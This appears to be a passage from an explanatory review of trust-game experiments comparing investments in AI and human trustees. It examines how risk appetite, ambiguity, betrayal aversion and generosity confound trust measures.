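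If a player adjusts her estimate of the repayment rate equally after good and bad results, it eventually settles around the true rate. If her adjustments after bad results are half as large, a trustee that repays 25 percent of the time will seem to repay 40 percent of the time, and a 50 percent trustee will seem like a 67 percent one. The adjustments in the experiment may have been different sizes, but the same record would still leave participants with a better opinion of the AI than of the human. According to the model, participants' choices also followed their estimates less closely with AI. The paper interprets this as exploration, though it would also make investments respond less to the return rate.

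Tan and colleagues describe trust in AI as more resilient. Resilience helps players paired with the 75 percent trustee, which fails one time in four, because those who give up after a failure lose later profits. But resilience also means continuing to hand money to the 25 percent trustee despite evidence that this trustee usually fails.

Other experiments suggest that people are better at learning which partners to trust. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* paired participants with more or less trustworthy partners, described as human or AI, in a 50-round game. As they played, participants learned to invest more in the trustworthy partners. The longer game may have helped, since participants in the experiment by Tan and colleagues played only 20 rounds.

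To learn whom to trust, people also need to know whose behaviour they have seen. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, 2025) reports a version of the trust game in which people chose between possible partners or kept their money. When the experimenters hid which partners were bots, people attributed the bots' behaviour to humans and vice versa. When the experimenters identified the bots, people chose them less often at first, but gradually came to choose them more often than humans as they learned how each type behaved. A single-round game would have recorded only the initial reluctance.

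### The right rate and the right cases

In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, the program decided each repayment at random. A participant who learned every trustee's return rate would therefore know which trustees to invest in, but not which rounds would pay. Her best policy with a profitable trustee would be to invest every time, even though the trustee that repays 75 percent of the time will fail to repay in about five of 20 rounds.

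People often have other information they can use to judge an AI's advice. A doctor can look at the X-ray herself and may notice that the program has mistaken a shadow for a tumour.

Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow AI advice from how well they choose when to follow it. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when it disagrees with her initial answer. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often, but always in the cases where the AI's advantage over her is greatest. If this ideal decision-maker would do better at some other rate, the difference is the loss from relying on the AI too often or too rarely. If the person does worse than the ideal decision-maker at the same rate, the difference is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

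Suppose the doctor and the program disagree about 100 X-rays, and the program is right about 60 of them. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would follow the program in those 60 cases and make no errors. If she also followed it in ten other cases, she would be following it too often and would make ten errors. If she followed it in 60 cases chosen at random, she would be following it exactly as often as she should, but she would make 48 errors on average. Someone who checked only how often she followed the program would prefer the doctor who made 48 errors to the one who made ten.

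Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with advice from an AI. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they encouraged over-reliance. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little, and far less than following it on the wrong questions did.

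The size of that loss depends on how well anyone could have identified the wrong answers. The main analysis assumes an ideal decision-maker with hindsight, which overstates what a real person could achieve. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated it with a more cautious estimate and reached the same conclusions. A repeated trust game with fixed return rates could show whether people rely on an AI too much or too little overall, but it would not detect the kind of mistake that most reduced these participants' performance.

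## How much of the investment reflects appetite for risk?

Two investors can agree about how trustworthy a machine is and still send it very different amounts, because one minds losing money more than the other does. An experimenter who sees only the amounts may conclude that they disagree about the machine.

### One belief, three investments

Suppose an investor has $10 and believes that the trustee will return half of the tripled sum with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. If she sends *x* dollars, she ends with 10 + *x*/2 when the trustee pays and 10 − *x* when it doesn't. Each dollar she sends earns her 20 cents on average, so if she is risk-neutral, she sends all $10.

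Someone who dislikes risk values an extra dollar less when she already has more money. Economists describe this with a utility function, which converts an amount of money into how much it is worth to her. Under logarithmic utility, doubling her money halves the value of an extra dollar, and she chooses the *x* that maximizes

0.8 ln(10 + *x*/2) + 0.2 ln(10 − *x*).

At the best amount, the expected benefit of sending slightly more equals the expected cost:

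0.4/(10 + *x*/2) = 0.2/(10 − *x*).

The solution is *x* = 4, so she sends $4.

Logarithmic utility is the γ = 1 case of a family of functions with constant relative risk aversion, in which γ determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as the investor's money grows. If γ = 2, doubling her money cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was, and she sends about $2.16. The table shows what each investor would send at three beliefs.

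| Believed chance that the trustee pays | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic utility (γ = 1) | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | $10 | $1.00 | $0.51 |
| 80 percent | $10 | $4.00 | $2.16 |
| 90 percent | $10 | $7.00 | $4.28 |

An experimenter has the opposite problem, because he sees the investment and wants to know the belief. If $4 is the best amount for an investor, the probability *p* that she assigns to being paid satisfies

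*p*/(1 − *p*) = 2^(γ + 1).

If an investor with logarithmic utility sends $4, *p* is 0.80, meaning she expects the trustee to fail one time in five. For an investor with γ = 2 who sends the same amount, *p* is 0.89, or one failure in nine. Both get the same trust score. A risk-neutral investor might also send $4 if she puts the chance at exactly two thirds, because her expected payoff is then the same whatever she sends.

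The example assumes that the investor thinks only about the $10. Under logarithmic utility, her best investment is 40 percent of all the money she counts, so if she also counts $15 of her own, she sends the whole $10. In practice, people are cautious even with very small sums. Houser, Schunk and Winter (2010), in *Distinguishing trust from risk*, gave students at the University of Mannheim ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid €2.00 or €1.60, and a riskier one, which paid €3.85 or €0.10. The chance of the higher prize rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. A risk-neutral person would pick the safer lottery four times, and 76 percent of the students picked it more often.

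### A die in Paraguay

To test whether real investors behave like those in the table, researchers can measure each person's appetite for risk separately. Schechter did this with villagers in Paraguay and found that those who bet more on the roll of a die also sent more in the trust game.

The trust game and the gamble were similar by design. In each, a villager received 8,000 guaraníes and could stake nothing, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or the full amount. In the gamble, the villager rolled a die. A one lost the stake, a two returned half of it, and a three returned all of it. A four, five or six returned 1.5, 2 or 2.5 times the stake, respectively. The average return was therefore 125 percent of the stake, close to the 130 percent that investors got back from trustees in the trust game. The villagers won about two days' wages on average, so they had good reason to choose carefully.

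Forty percent of the villagers staked the same amount in both games. Among villagers of similar age, wealth, education and other characteristics, those who bet 1,000 guaraníes more on the die sent about 277 more to the trustee. Adding the bet to Schechter's statistical model raised the share of the variation in investment it explained from 22 to 28 percent. Appetite for risk clearly mattered, but most of the differences between villagers had other causes. Schechter calls the bet a crude measure because it records how someone played one game on one day. The increase of six percentage points may therefore understate the importance of risk appetite.

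The order of the games is a weakness. The villagers all gambled first, which may have led them to see the trust game as another gamble. Chetty (2017), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Risk-Trust Confound*, adds that the villagers already knew what they had won on the die when they decided how much to entrust. Schechter found no sign that lucky rolls changed investments. She also found that villagers' bets did not predict how much they returned as trustees, a role that involves no risk. This suggests that they distinguished between the two kinds of decision, but it doesn't rule out that the die made investors think about risk more than they otherwise would have. She recommends repeating the experiment with the order reversed in some villages.

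Accounting for the bets weakened the apparent effects of both wealth and gender on trust. In studies that compare how much men and women, or rich and poor people, entrust to an AI, differences in risk appetite could likewise look like differences in trust.

When researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues did, each version gets about the same mix of cautious and bold investors, so a difference in investment between versions is unlikely to come from a different mix. But investors' appetite for risk still affects the size of that difference. If a new design made everyone think the chatbot had a 90 percent chance of paying instead of 80 percent, investors with logarithmic utility would send $3 more, while risk-neutral investors would send no more because they were already sending everything.

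### Experiments that found no link

*Is Trust a Risky Decision?* (Eckel and Wilson, 2004) compared a trust game with three measures of risk-taking. According to Chetty, investors had to send all or none of their $10. They also answered a 40-question survey about thrill-seeking, made the ten lottery choices that Houser and colleagues later used, and chose between a guaranteed $10 and a card gamble. The gamble paid between $0 and $20, with odds designed to match the returns in the trust game. Eckel and Wilson found no correlation between these measures and the decision to trust.

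Other researchers have criticized the measures. Houser and colleagues point out that the lottery choices didn't predict who took the card gamble either, so their failure to predict trust is weak evidence about trust. Schechter objects that the stakes were too small to reveal the risk aversion of American students, three quarters of whom preferred the gamble to a sure amount with the same average payoff. Chetty notes that an all-or-nothing choice gives less information than letting participants choose the amount, and that 38 percent of the participants in this study of trust between people didn't believe they were paired with a real person.

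Houser and colleagues tried to solve the first of these problems by including games in which risk attitudes ought to matter. They had 204 students play the investor in one of four versions of the trust game. In two versions the trustees were human, and investors either received no information about how trustees behave or saw the returns from an earlier experiment. In the other two, a computer chose its return from those earlier returns, which investors saw in a graph. Any money the computer kept went to a passive participant in one version and to nobody in the other.

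Houser and colleagues used the lottery choices to classify investors as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. In the two computer versions combined, 61 percent of the risk-averse investors sent at least 4 of their 10 units, compared with 92 percent of the risk-seeking investors. With human trustees, the figures were 61 and 70 percent. The researchers conclude that risk attitudes predict decisions in the computer games but not in the corresponding games with people, which supports reading the investment as trust.

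The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks. The gap was about 30 percentage points with the computer and about 10 with people, but only 26 risk-seeking investors played with the computer and 23 with people, so chance could easily explain the difference. The lottery results also had no simple correlation with investment in either kind of game, and the link in the computer game appeared only after the researchers sorted investors into groups. They accept that risk attitudes may influence trust in a way their experiment didn't detect.

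### Estimating preferences from every choice

Counting how often someone picks the safer lottery gives a coarse score, and a careless choice changes that score as much as a deliberate one. Chetty instead used a structural model, an equation for how people choose that allows for mistakes. Fitting the model means finding the risk preferences that make people's actual choices most likely.

The model also allowed for people who distort probabilities. Students at the University of Cape Town tended to overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate or large ones. Such distortion can greatly affect investment. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility believes that the trustee will pay with probability 0.8 but weights this as if it were 0.7. She sends $1 instead of $4, although neither her belief about the trustee nor her utility function has changed.

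Like Houser and colleagues, Chetty compared human with computer trustees. Risk preferences predicted investment in both, and someone who seemed trusting might therefore merely enjoy risk. Investment also depended on whether the trustee was a person or a computer, so risk preferences were only part of the explanation. This conclusion assumes that the model's equation reasonably describes how people choose, an assumption that simpler correlations don't require.

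Chetty, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2021) later returned to the question in *The trust game does not (only) measure trust*. Montoya Herrera and Willinger (2025), in *Are risk-tolerant individuals more trustful?*, cite it as one of four papers that found a positive association between risk tolerance and trust. They cite eight others that found no association and one with mixed results.

Their own study used a representative sample of 1,154 people from the French population. People who were more willing to take risks generally said they trusted others more, and nine of the 16 relationships tested were statistically significant. But Montoya Herrera and Willinger measured trust with survey questions instead of a trust game, so the study doesn't show what an investment measures. The link was also strongest when participants rated their own willingness to take risks. Some people may choose high numbers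 on any scale, which would make their answers about risk and trust agree. That habit is less likely to explain the relationship between general trust and the paid measure of risk tolerance. This relationship suggests that replacing the game with a questionnaire isn't enough to remove the influence of risk.

### Noisy measures of risk

Counting eight failures against four successes would be misleading, because a study that measures appetite for risk poorly will often miss a real link. The Max Planck Society's *Risk preference is a relatively stable personality trait* describes a study in which participants took 39 tests of risk preference in a day. Their answers about hypothetical situations and about risks they took in real life gave similar estimates of their appetite for risk, but the behavioural tests often disagreed with one another. Participants' behaviour depended heavily on the task,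 such as whether it presented the risk as part of a game or more abstractly.

Noise makes a correlation look smaller than it is. Suppose the true correlation between appetite for risk and investment is 0.5, but half of the variation in each measure is noise. The expected observed correlation is then only 0.25. Houser and colleagues had 48 investors in each of the human versions they ran. With that many investors, a correlation of 0.25 would fail to reach statistical significance more often than not.

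Noise also makes it harder to correct for risk. If researchers adjust investments using a noisy measure of risk preference, part of the effect of risk remains, and they may mistake it for trust. In *Decomposing Trust*, Engelmann, Friedrichsen and colleagues (2023) avoid this by changing the game. They compare an all-or-nothing trust game with control versions that each remove one or more possible reasons for sending money: risk attitudes, preferences about how to divide money, betrayal aversion, and beliefs about whether the trustee will repay.

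Suppose that 60 percent of investors send money to a person, and 70 percent do so when a random device with the same known odds replaces the person's decision. The risk and the payoffs are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference. Because the design holds risk constant, researchers don't need an accurate risk score for each investor. The comparison shows how much a factor matters across a group, but researchers can't use it to tell whether a particular investor sent $4 out of caution or doubt.

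### Unknown odds

Economists distinguish risk, where people know the odds, from ambiguity, where they don't. Many people dislike ambiguity more than risk. Lotteries in risk tests have known odds, but an investor in a trust game usually has to guess how likely the trustee is to repay. A risk test may therefore be a poor guide to the investor's attitude to ambiguity.

Houser and colleagues ran two versions of the game with human trustees, and the results suggest that ambiguity might discourage people from investing. Eleven of the 48 investors who had no information about trustees sent nothing, compared with three of the 48 who saw how earlier trustees had behaved. The difference was largest among risk-averse investors, of whom seven of 18 sent nothing without the information and none of 20 with it. These groups are small, and the researchers ran the two versions 17 months apart, so the students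 may have differed in other ways. But Chetty found that information about earlier trustees made no difference.

Ambiguity is a particular concern with AI. People have a lifetime of experience guessing what a stranger will do with $15, but probably none of watching a language model make the same decision. An investor might expect the same average return from both and still send less to the model because she is less sure of her estimate. If she sent more after a few rounds, she might have become more certain about the model without expecting a higher return from it. This could explain some of the initial reluctance that fades with experience, as it did when Jiang's participants learned how bots behaved.

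### A trust game with known odds

Fairley, Sanfey and colleagues (2014), in *Trust and risk revisited*, suspected that lottery tests also fail because people treat risks from other people's decisions differently from risks from a random device. They compared this to choosing between two roads on which a driver is equally likely to hit a branch. On one road the branch may have fallen by accident, and on the other somebody may have put it there deliberately.

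To measure attitudes to the second kind of risk, they designed a trust game in which investors knew the odds but people still decided whether to repay. Each of the 92 students at Utrecht University had 10 tokens worth 50 cents each. Trustees could return half of the tripled sum or nothing. Each investor learned that a computer would match her with one of four trustees, who had to decide without knowing how much she had sent. She then chose how much to send for each possible number of trustees willing to repay, from none to four. At the end, the experimenters counted the willing trustees and used the amount she had chosen for that number.

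The students also played a standard version in which they chose a single amount without knowing how many trustees would repay. Those who took more risk in the version with known odds also sent more in the standard version. When the researchers divided the students into three groups by this new measure of risk preference, the boldest group sent on average nearly four tokens more than the most cautious. The usual lottery choices did not significantly predict investment and had almost no correlation with the new measure.

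Fairley and colleagues conclude that appetite for risk does explain trusting decisions when researchers measure it in the right setting. The new measure's advantage over lottery choices depends partly on the statistic. The ordinary correlation with trusting decisions was 0.24 for the new measure and 0.15 for lottery choices, a small difference in a sample of 92 students. The rank correlations, which compare the order of the students' scores and so limit the influence of extreme values, were 0.34 and 0.11.

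The two trust games are also so similar that something other than risk may link them. About 30 percent of the students sent tokens even when they knew that all four trustees would keep everything. They weren't taking a risk in that case, because they were certain to lose the tokens. The link was still there after Fairley and colleagues dropped every student who sent tokens in this case or held some back when all four trustees would repay. The choices of the remaining 51 students make more sense as responses to risk.

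At known odds, students sent an average of 1.02 tokens when no trustees were willing to repay, 1.83 when one was, 3.45 when two were, 6.28 when three were and 8.59 when four were. A risk-neutral investor, who aims only to earn as much as possible on average, would have sent nothing in the first three cases and all 10 tokens in the last two. The students responded to the odds, but sent more than that investor would to unreliable groups and less to reliable ones.

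Caution can explain why participants held back tokens when three of the four trustees would repay, but not why they sent 3.45 tokens when only two would, since they could then expect to lose a quarter of what they sent. Participants knew exactly how reliable the trustees were, but if they had made the same investments in a machine, an experimenter might have concluded that they had misjudged its reliability.

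### A control for risk or a measure of trust

The computer that Houser and colleagues used as a control works almost the same way as the robot in Schniter and colleagues' experiment. The table compares the two.

| | Houser and colleagues | Schniter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How the machine decides | Draws from returns that people made in an earlier trust game | Draws from returns that people made in an earlier trust game |
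| Who gets the money it keeps | Nobody, or a passive participant | Nobody, or a passive participant |
| What investors learn about returns | A graph of how often each return occurs | The rule, without the returns themselves |
| What the machine is called | Computer | Robot |
| How the researchers interpret the investment | Risk-taking | Trust in a robot |

The same decision therefore counts as risk-taking in one study and as trust in the other. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) describes the participants in Houser's computer version as gambling on a computer's responses, and that description would fit the robot game nearly as well.

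The remaining difference is what investors knew. Those who saw the graph all had the same information about the computer, so their investments differed mostly for reasons other than their opinions of it. Schniter's investors had to estimate the returns themselves, and those who expected more could reasonably send more. But they were estimating how people behave, so investments in either design could reflect little of what investors thought of the machine itself.

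In both experiments, investments in a person were more spread out than investments in a machine. Houser and colleagues found that investors were more likely to send nothing or everything to a person, and more likely to send a middling amount to a computer. In the experiment by Schniter and colleagues, the standard deviation of investments was $3.64 for the human trustee, $2.99 for the robot playing alone and $2.86 for the robot playing for a person. If the result from Mannheim is right, risk preferences predict investment in such a machine better than investment in a person, so researchers have more need to control for them when studying trust in robots. If Chetty's result is right, researchers need to control for them in both cases.

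An ordinary test of risk tolerance can look even more like a trust game with a machine. Montoya Herrera and Willinger gave participants €20 and let them put any part of it, in steps of €2, into a lottery that was equally likely to triple the stake or lose it. They used the amount invested as a measure of risk tolerance. If they had described the lottery as a robot trustee that returns either the whole tripled stake or nothing, they could have called the same amount a measure of trust.

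This criticism applies to some games with AI more than others. When Dvorak and colleagues used ChatGPT as the trustee, investors had to judge how it would treat them, so someone who thought well of it had a reason to invest that she would not have had with a lottery. Her investment therefore partly reflects her trust in ChatGPT, along with her attitudes to risk and ambiguity. An experimenter could estimate how much reflects risk by having the same people invest in a lottery with the odds they expect from ChatGPT. If they invested the same amount in both, their investment in ChatGPT would reflect only their expectations and their willingness to gamble on them.

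### Betrayal by people and by machines

Losing money to a person who chose to keep it may feel worse than losing it to bad luck. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser called the resulting reluctance to trust betrayal aversion. Fairley and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked investors how high the probability of meeting a trustworthy partner had to be before they would trust. They then asked a similar question about a lottery with the same payoffs. Investors were more willing to bet on the lottery than on the person.

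In the worked example, a risk-neutral investor needs the trustee to repay at least two thirds of the time. Suppose she minds a dollar lost to betrayal twice as much as a dollar lost by chance. If she believes a person will repay with probability *p*, each dollar she sends gives her an expected gain of 0.5*p* and an expected loss that feels like 2(1 − *p*). These are equal when *p* is 0.8, so she needs a person to repay at least 80 percent of the time. If a machine's failures feel like bad luck to her, she still needs the machine to repay only 67 percent of the time. She would send $10 to a machine she expects to repay 70 percent of the time and nothing to a person she expects to repay 75 percent of the time. Her investments would suggest that she trusts the machine more, although she thinks the person is more likely to repay.

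Researchers disagree about how common betrayal aversion is. Fairley and colleagues report that one later study found no difference between trust and risk, and that results by Fetchenhauer and Dunning contradict those of Bohnet and Zeckhauser. They also criticize the original design because investors didn't know the actual probability in either game and may have imagined different ones for the lottery and for people. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, which introduces a way to measure betrayal aversion in individuals, reports no significant relationship between it and risk aversion. If the two are unrelated, adjusting for people's lottery choices would not remove the effect of betrayal aversion from the data.

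Two recent experiments suggest that people feel less aversion to betrayal, or none, when they play with machines. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025) had investors play with either a person or a machine that reproduced people's choices with the same probabilities. Playing with the machine didn't affect investors' attitudes to ambiguity or their beliefs about how others would behave. Even after the researchers took these into account, investors trusted people less than the machine. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger towards human trustees while investors were still deciding.

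Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues (2025) studied financial advisers in *Till Tech Do Us Part*. Participants in an experimental market could delegate to an adviser that was either a human or an algorithm, with the same risk of betrayal from each. Betrayal aversion made participants significantly less willing to delegate to the human, which reduced their later earnings by 20 percent. The researchers found no betrayal aversion towards the algorithm and no resulting loss of earnings. This experiment is closer to everyday reliance than a trust game is, because participants were deciding whether to use expert help. Because the reluctance caused by betrayal aversion lowered earnings, it was a form of under-reliance on the human adviser.

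Schniter and colleagues' results only partly fit this account. Their investors were less angry with robots but didn't send them noticeably more money, though the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest effect of betrayal aversion.

Investors in the experiments by Dvorak and colleagues and by Samson and Zaleskiewicz sent less money to AI than to people. Betrayal aversion therefore can't be the only difference between the two, because on its own it would never lead investors to send less to a machine. These investors had reason to expect the AI to behave differently from a person, whereas Delle Foglie and colleagues and Kormylo and colleagues kept the risk the same. Expecting a machine to return little can easily outweigh the comfort of knowing that it can't betray anyone.

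It is also unclear whether people would feel the same about a machine that seems to have its own aims. A program that draws its answer from a list has no intention to cheat, so investors who know how it works have little reason to feel betrayed. They might feel betrayed by a chatbot that talks warmly about food for four minutes and then keeps the money, particularly if the instructions said that it wanted the points for itself. In the experiment by Samson and Zaleskiewicz, the selfish AI received less than the selfish human. Participants may have expected the AI to return less, or disliked the thought of being cheated by it, and we can't tell which from the amounts alone.

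## How much is generosity, and who gets the money sent to a machine?

In the experiment by Fairley and colleagues, about 30 percent of the students sent tokens even when they knew that every trustee would keep them. They may have been giving the tokens away. The trust game makes giving attractive because the experimenter triples the money, so an investor who gives up $4 makes the trustee $12 richer. If she means it as a gift, the amount doesn't measure what she expects back, and if the trustee returns nothing, we would be wrong to conclude that the investor trusted too much.

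### A game without repayment

The economist James Cox designed three games to separate trust from generosity. EconPort's *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* describes the version he published in 2004. Different people play each game. The first is the ordinary trust game, in which both players start with $10. The second, which economists call a dictator game, is the same except that the trustee can't return anything. Money sent in the second game can't reflect trust, because the investor has no repayment to hope for.

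The third game does the same for trustees. Each trustee receives $10 plus the amount a trustee in the first game received, and the other player receives what the investor paired with that first-game trustee kept. The players don't know where these amounts come from. Since nobody has chosen to send the trustee money, a trustee who hands some over is not returning a favour.

Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi report that investors sent an average of $5.97 when the trustee could repay them and $3.63 when the trustee couldn't. The difference of $2.34, or 39 percent of the investment, is attributed to trust. Trustees returned an average of $4.94 in the trust game and handed over $2.06 in the third game. That difference of $2.88, or 58 percent of the amount returned, is attributed to reciprocity.

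An early draft, *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (Cox, 2000), defines an action as trusting only if it could leave the person with an outcome she likes less. By this definition, only the amount an investor sends in the trust game beyond what she would give in the dictator game counts as trust. Suppose she would give a stranger $4 in the dictator game. If she sends $4 in the trust game and gets nothing back, she ends up with the outcome she would have chosen anyway, so she hasn't risked anything. If she sends $6, she has put the last $2 at risk.

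The experiment in that draft had a very different result from the published one. Investors sent $6.00 in the trust game and $5.81 in the dictator game. Trust would therefore explain only 3 percent of what they sent in the trust game, and Cox concluded that there was no evidence of it. These averages exclude three participants who seemed to have misunderstood the dictator game and one who had taken part before. Including them, people gave slightly more in the dictator game ($6.14) than in the trust game. But the groups had only 30 and 38 people, so the true difference could have been as large as about $1.50.

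Later experiments agree better with the published result, at least for investors. In *Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2017), investors recruited through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs each received $1. They sent an average of 62 cents when the trustee could repay them and 36 cents when the trustee couldn't. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity* (Drucker, Horn and colleagues, 2026), participants in the United States played the three games online, and investors again sent less when the trustee couldn't repay them. The researchers describe this study as the first such replication outside a university, although Mayo and colleagues had also used online workers.

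Neither online study clearly reproduced the result for trustees. In the experiment by Mayo and colleagues, trustees returned 63 cents in the trust game and handed over 54 cents in the third game, a difference that chance could explain. Drucker and colleagues also found no significant difference. Trustees may share money mainly because they have more of it than the investor. Di Bartolomeo and Papa (2015), in *Trust and reciprocity*, did find evidence of reciprocity after accounting for how unequal the players were when the trustee decided. The result for investors doesn't depend on the trustees' motive, because an investor can reasonably expect some money back whether trustees are grateful or just dislike inequality.

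### The same people in both games

Cox compared groups of different people, so his method can't show how generous any particular investor was. Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006), in *Decomposing trust and trustworthiness*, had the same people play both games. They recruited 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States, 179 of whom were investors. Investors started with 100 units of currency and sent an average of 45 in the trust game. In a dictator game that also tripled the money, students gave an average of 24. The table compares these results with the others.

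| Experiment | Sent when the trustee could repay | Sent when the trustee couldn't | Share left for trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox, 2000 draft | $6.00 of $10 | $5.81 of $10 | 3 percent |
| Cox, 2004 | $5.97 of $10 | $3.63 of $10 | 39 percent |
| Ashraf and colleagues | 45 of 100 units | 24 of 100 units | 47 percent |
| Mayo and colleagues | $0.62 of $1 | $0.36 of $1 | 42 percent |

Ashraf and colleagues also asked investors how much they expected back. As mentioned earlier, only 36 percent of those who sent money expected a profit. Another 26 percent expected to break even, and 38 percent expected a loss.

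Even so, expectations explained most of the differences between investors. A statistical model with only background characteristics and attitudes to trust and risk explained 15 percent of the variation in investment. Adding what each person gave in the tripled dictator game raised this to 31 percent, adding expectations instead raised it to 58 percent, and adding both raised it to 62 percent.

This is consistent with the table, where gifts could account for about half of the average investment. If every investor included a gift of $3, generosity would account for much of the average but none of the differences between people. So generosity could greatly inflate how much people seem to trust a machine while barely affecting which of them seem to trust it most. The importance of expectations may also be somewhat overstated, because the researchers didn't pay investors for accurate answers,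 and someone who has sent a lot may report high expectations to justify it.

Investors' expectations were mostly accurate, but those who sent all 100 units overestimated the trustees. They expected about 150 back, while trustees returned about 100 on average. Someone who sent 100 units without expecting any back would not have overestimated the trustees, although her investment would look the same.

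Having the same people play both games also creates problems. Those who played the dictator games first sent 37 units in the trust game, compared with 52 for those who played the trust game first. Another problem is that 24 investors sent less in the trust game than in the tripled dictator game, so subtracting one amount from the other would give them negative trust. Ashraf and colleagues take this as a sign that trust based on expectations is not just the difference between the two amounts. Betrayal aversion could produce this pattern, because a person might happily give money away but hate to see someone choose to keep it.

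Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi still recommend subtracting the amount each person gives in a dictator game from the amount they send in the trust game, where possible. They cite an experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri and Lata Gangadharan in which people sent $4.33 in the trust game and about $1.35 in a dictator game. The gap depended on how much people expected back, as it should if it measures trust. Researchers continue to use this measure, for example in *The role of future planning, patience, and risk tolerance for prospective reciprocity*.

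Events that have nothing to do with the trustee can also affect generosity. Powell, Wills and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of exposure to images of others' suffering and vulnerability*, studied 519 staff and students at British universities. Before playing the games, some participants saw distressing pictures, such as crying babies and starving children, and others saw neutral ones. Those who saw the distressing pictures gave more in the tripled dictator game. They also invested more in the trust game, but only if they trusted people at their university less and were high in empathy. Some of the extra investment may not have been generosity, since participants' explanations suggested that the pictures had also made them expect more back and worry less about risk.

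### Rich and poor trustees

Subtracting the amount sent in a dictator game from the amount sent in a trust game assumes that the games differ only in whether the trustee can repay. Brülhart and Usunier doubt this in *Verified Trust* (2008), the working paper behind their 2012 article. People may send money in a trust game partly because they are curious about what will happen next, and a dictator game has no next stage. In either game, they may also send money simply because the experimenter gives them the option. Such motives could make the difference between the games too large or too small as a measure of trust.

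Brülhart and Usunier therefore used only the trust game and varied how much money the trustee started with. Investors at the University of Lausanne had 10 Swiss francs for each trustee. Some trustees started with nothing, others with 10 or 20 francs, and investors knew which kind they were playing with. In two of the four sessions, each investor played with both a poor trustee and a rich one.

An investor who cares only about the other person's welfare should send more to a poor trustee, because the money will do more good. An investor who hopes for repayment should send at least as much to a rich trustee, who can more easily afford to repay. Investors in Lausanne did not send significantly more to poor trustees, but they did send more when they expected a higher rate of return. After accounting for expectations, the researchers found that generosity played at most a minor part.

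This result is compatible with Cox's because the two tests measure different kinds of generosity. Some people enjoy giving whether or not the recipient needs the money, which economists call warm glow. Someone who gives for this reason would send money in Cox's second game and treat rich and poor trustees alike. Cox's method would count that money as generosity, while Brülhart and Usunier deliberately classify warm glow as a random influence. Their result is therefore evidence against concern for the trustee's welfare as the main motive, but it doesn't show that investors send money only because they expect some back.

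For a researcher who wants to measure trust in an AI, money sent for the pleasure of giving is as misleading as money sent out of concern for the recipient. Cox's broader category, which includes both motives, is therefore more useful, even if subtraction is a poor way to estimate it. Brülhart and Usunier note that dictator-game gifts in Cox's experiments ranged from 61 to 97 percent of the corresponding investments.

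### Who earns the machine's money

When the trustee is a person, the investor knows who benefits from her generosity. A machine has no use for money, so she may wonder who will get what she sends. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed 160 studies of cooperation with machines. In 132 of them, the instructions didn't tell participants what would happen to the machine's earnings.

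The researchers then tested whether this information matters in an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States. 899 participants made decisions, and the others only received money. Each decision-maker played one of two games with a person or a machine, and the groups that played with a machine received different information about the machine's earnings.

In the dictator game, participants made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for them. In the other game, the partner first chose whether to accept a fixed division or let the participant decide. The participant then faced the same kind of choice as in the dictator game, but the partner's move could make generosity seem more or less deserved. The researchers paid participants for one randomly chosen round.

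Participants chose the generous option 29.9 percent of the time with a human partner. The table shows how often they chose it with a machine, combining both games, and how many of the earlier studies used each kind of instruction.

| Who receives the machine's earnings | Earlier studies | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer | 2 | 23.5 percent |
| Another person, not involved in the game | 7 | 24.3 percent |
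| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4 percent |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4 percent |
| No information | 132 | 14.5 percent |

Participants were much more generous to a machine when a person would benefit. In the dictator game, naming an uninvolved person as the beneficiary almost doubled sharing compared with giving no information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's project summary, *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. But participants were still less generous to a person who benefited through a machine than to one they played with directly.

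von Schenk and colleagues also estimated how much participants cared about the other side's earnings. In their model, a participant who is ahead of her partner values an outcome at

(1 − β) × her own earnings + β × her partner's earnings.

When a participant has more money than her partner, giving the partner another £1 raises her utility by β, and losing £1 herself lowers it by 1 − β. She will therefore pay up to β/(1 − β) pounds to give her partner £1. With a human partner, β was 0.35, so participants would pay a little over 50 pence. When a person stood behind the machine, β was about 0.25 and they would pay about 30 pence. β was close to zero in the other three groups. Participants who had less than their partner would pay almost nothing in any group, even to help a human.

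Reciprocity followed a similar pattern. Participants rewarded kind moves by a human or by a machine earning money for a human, but not by other machines. This may help explain why participants in Upadhyaya and Galizzi's experiment repaid bots less often than humans. The instructions didn't mention who would receive the bot's earnings, so participants may have thought exploiting it would hurt nobody.

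The researchers also sorted participants into types and called one spiteful because its members put a negative value on their partner's earnings. This type made up 11 percent of participants who played with a human and 55 percent of those told that nobody would receive the machine's earnings. The label makes the behaviour sound more hostile than it was, because few participants gave up money to reduce the payoff of a machine with no human beneficiary.

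### What uninformed players believe

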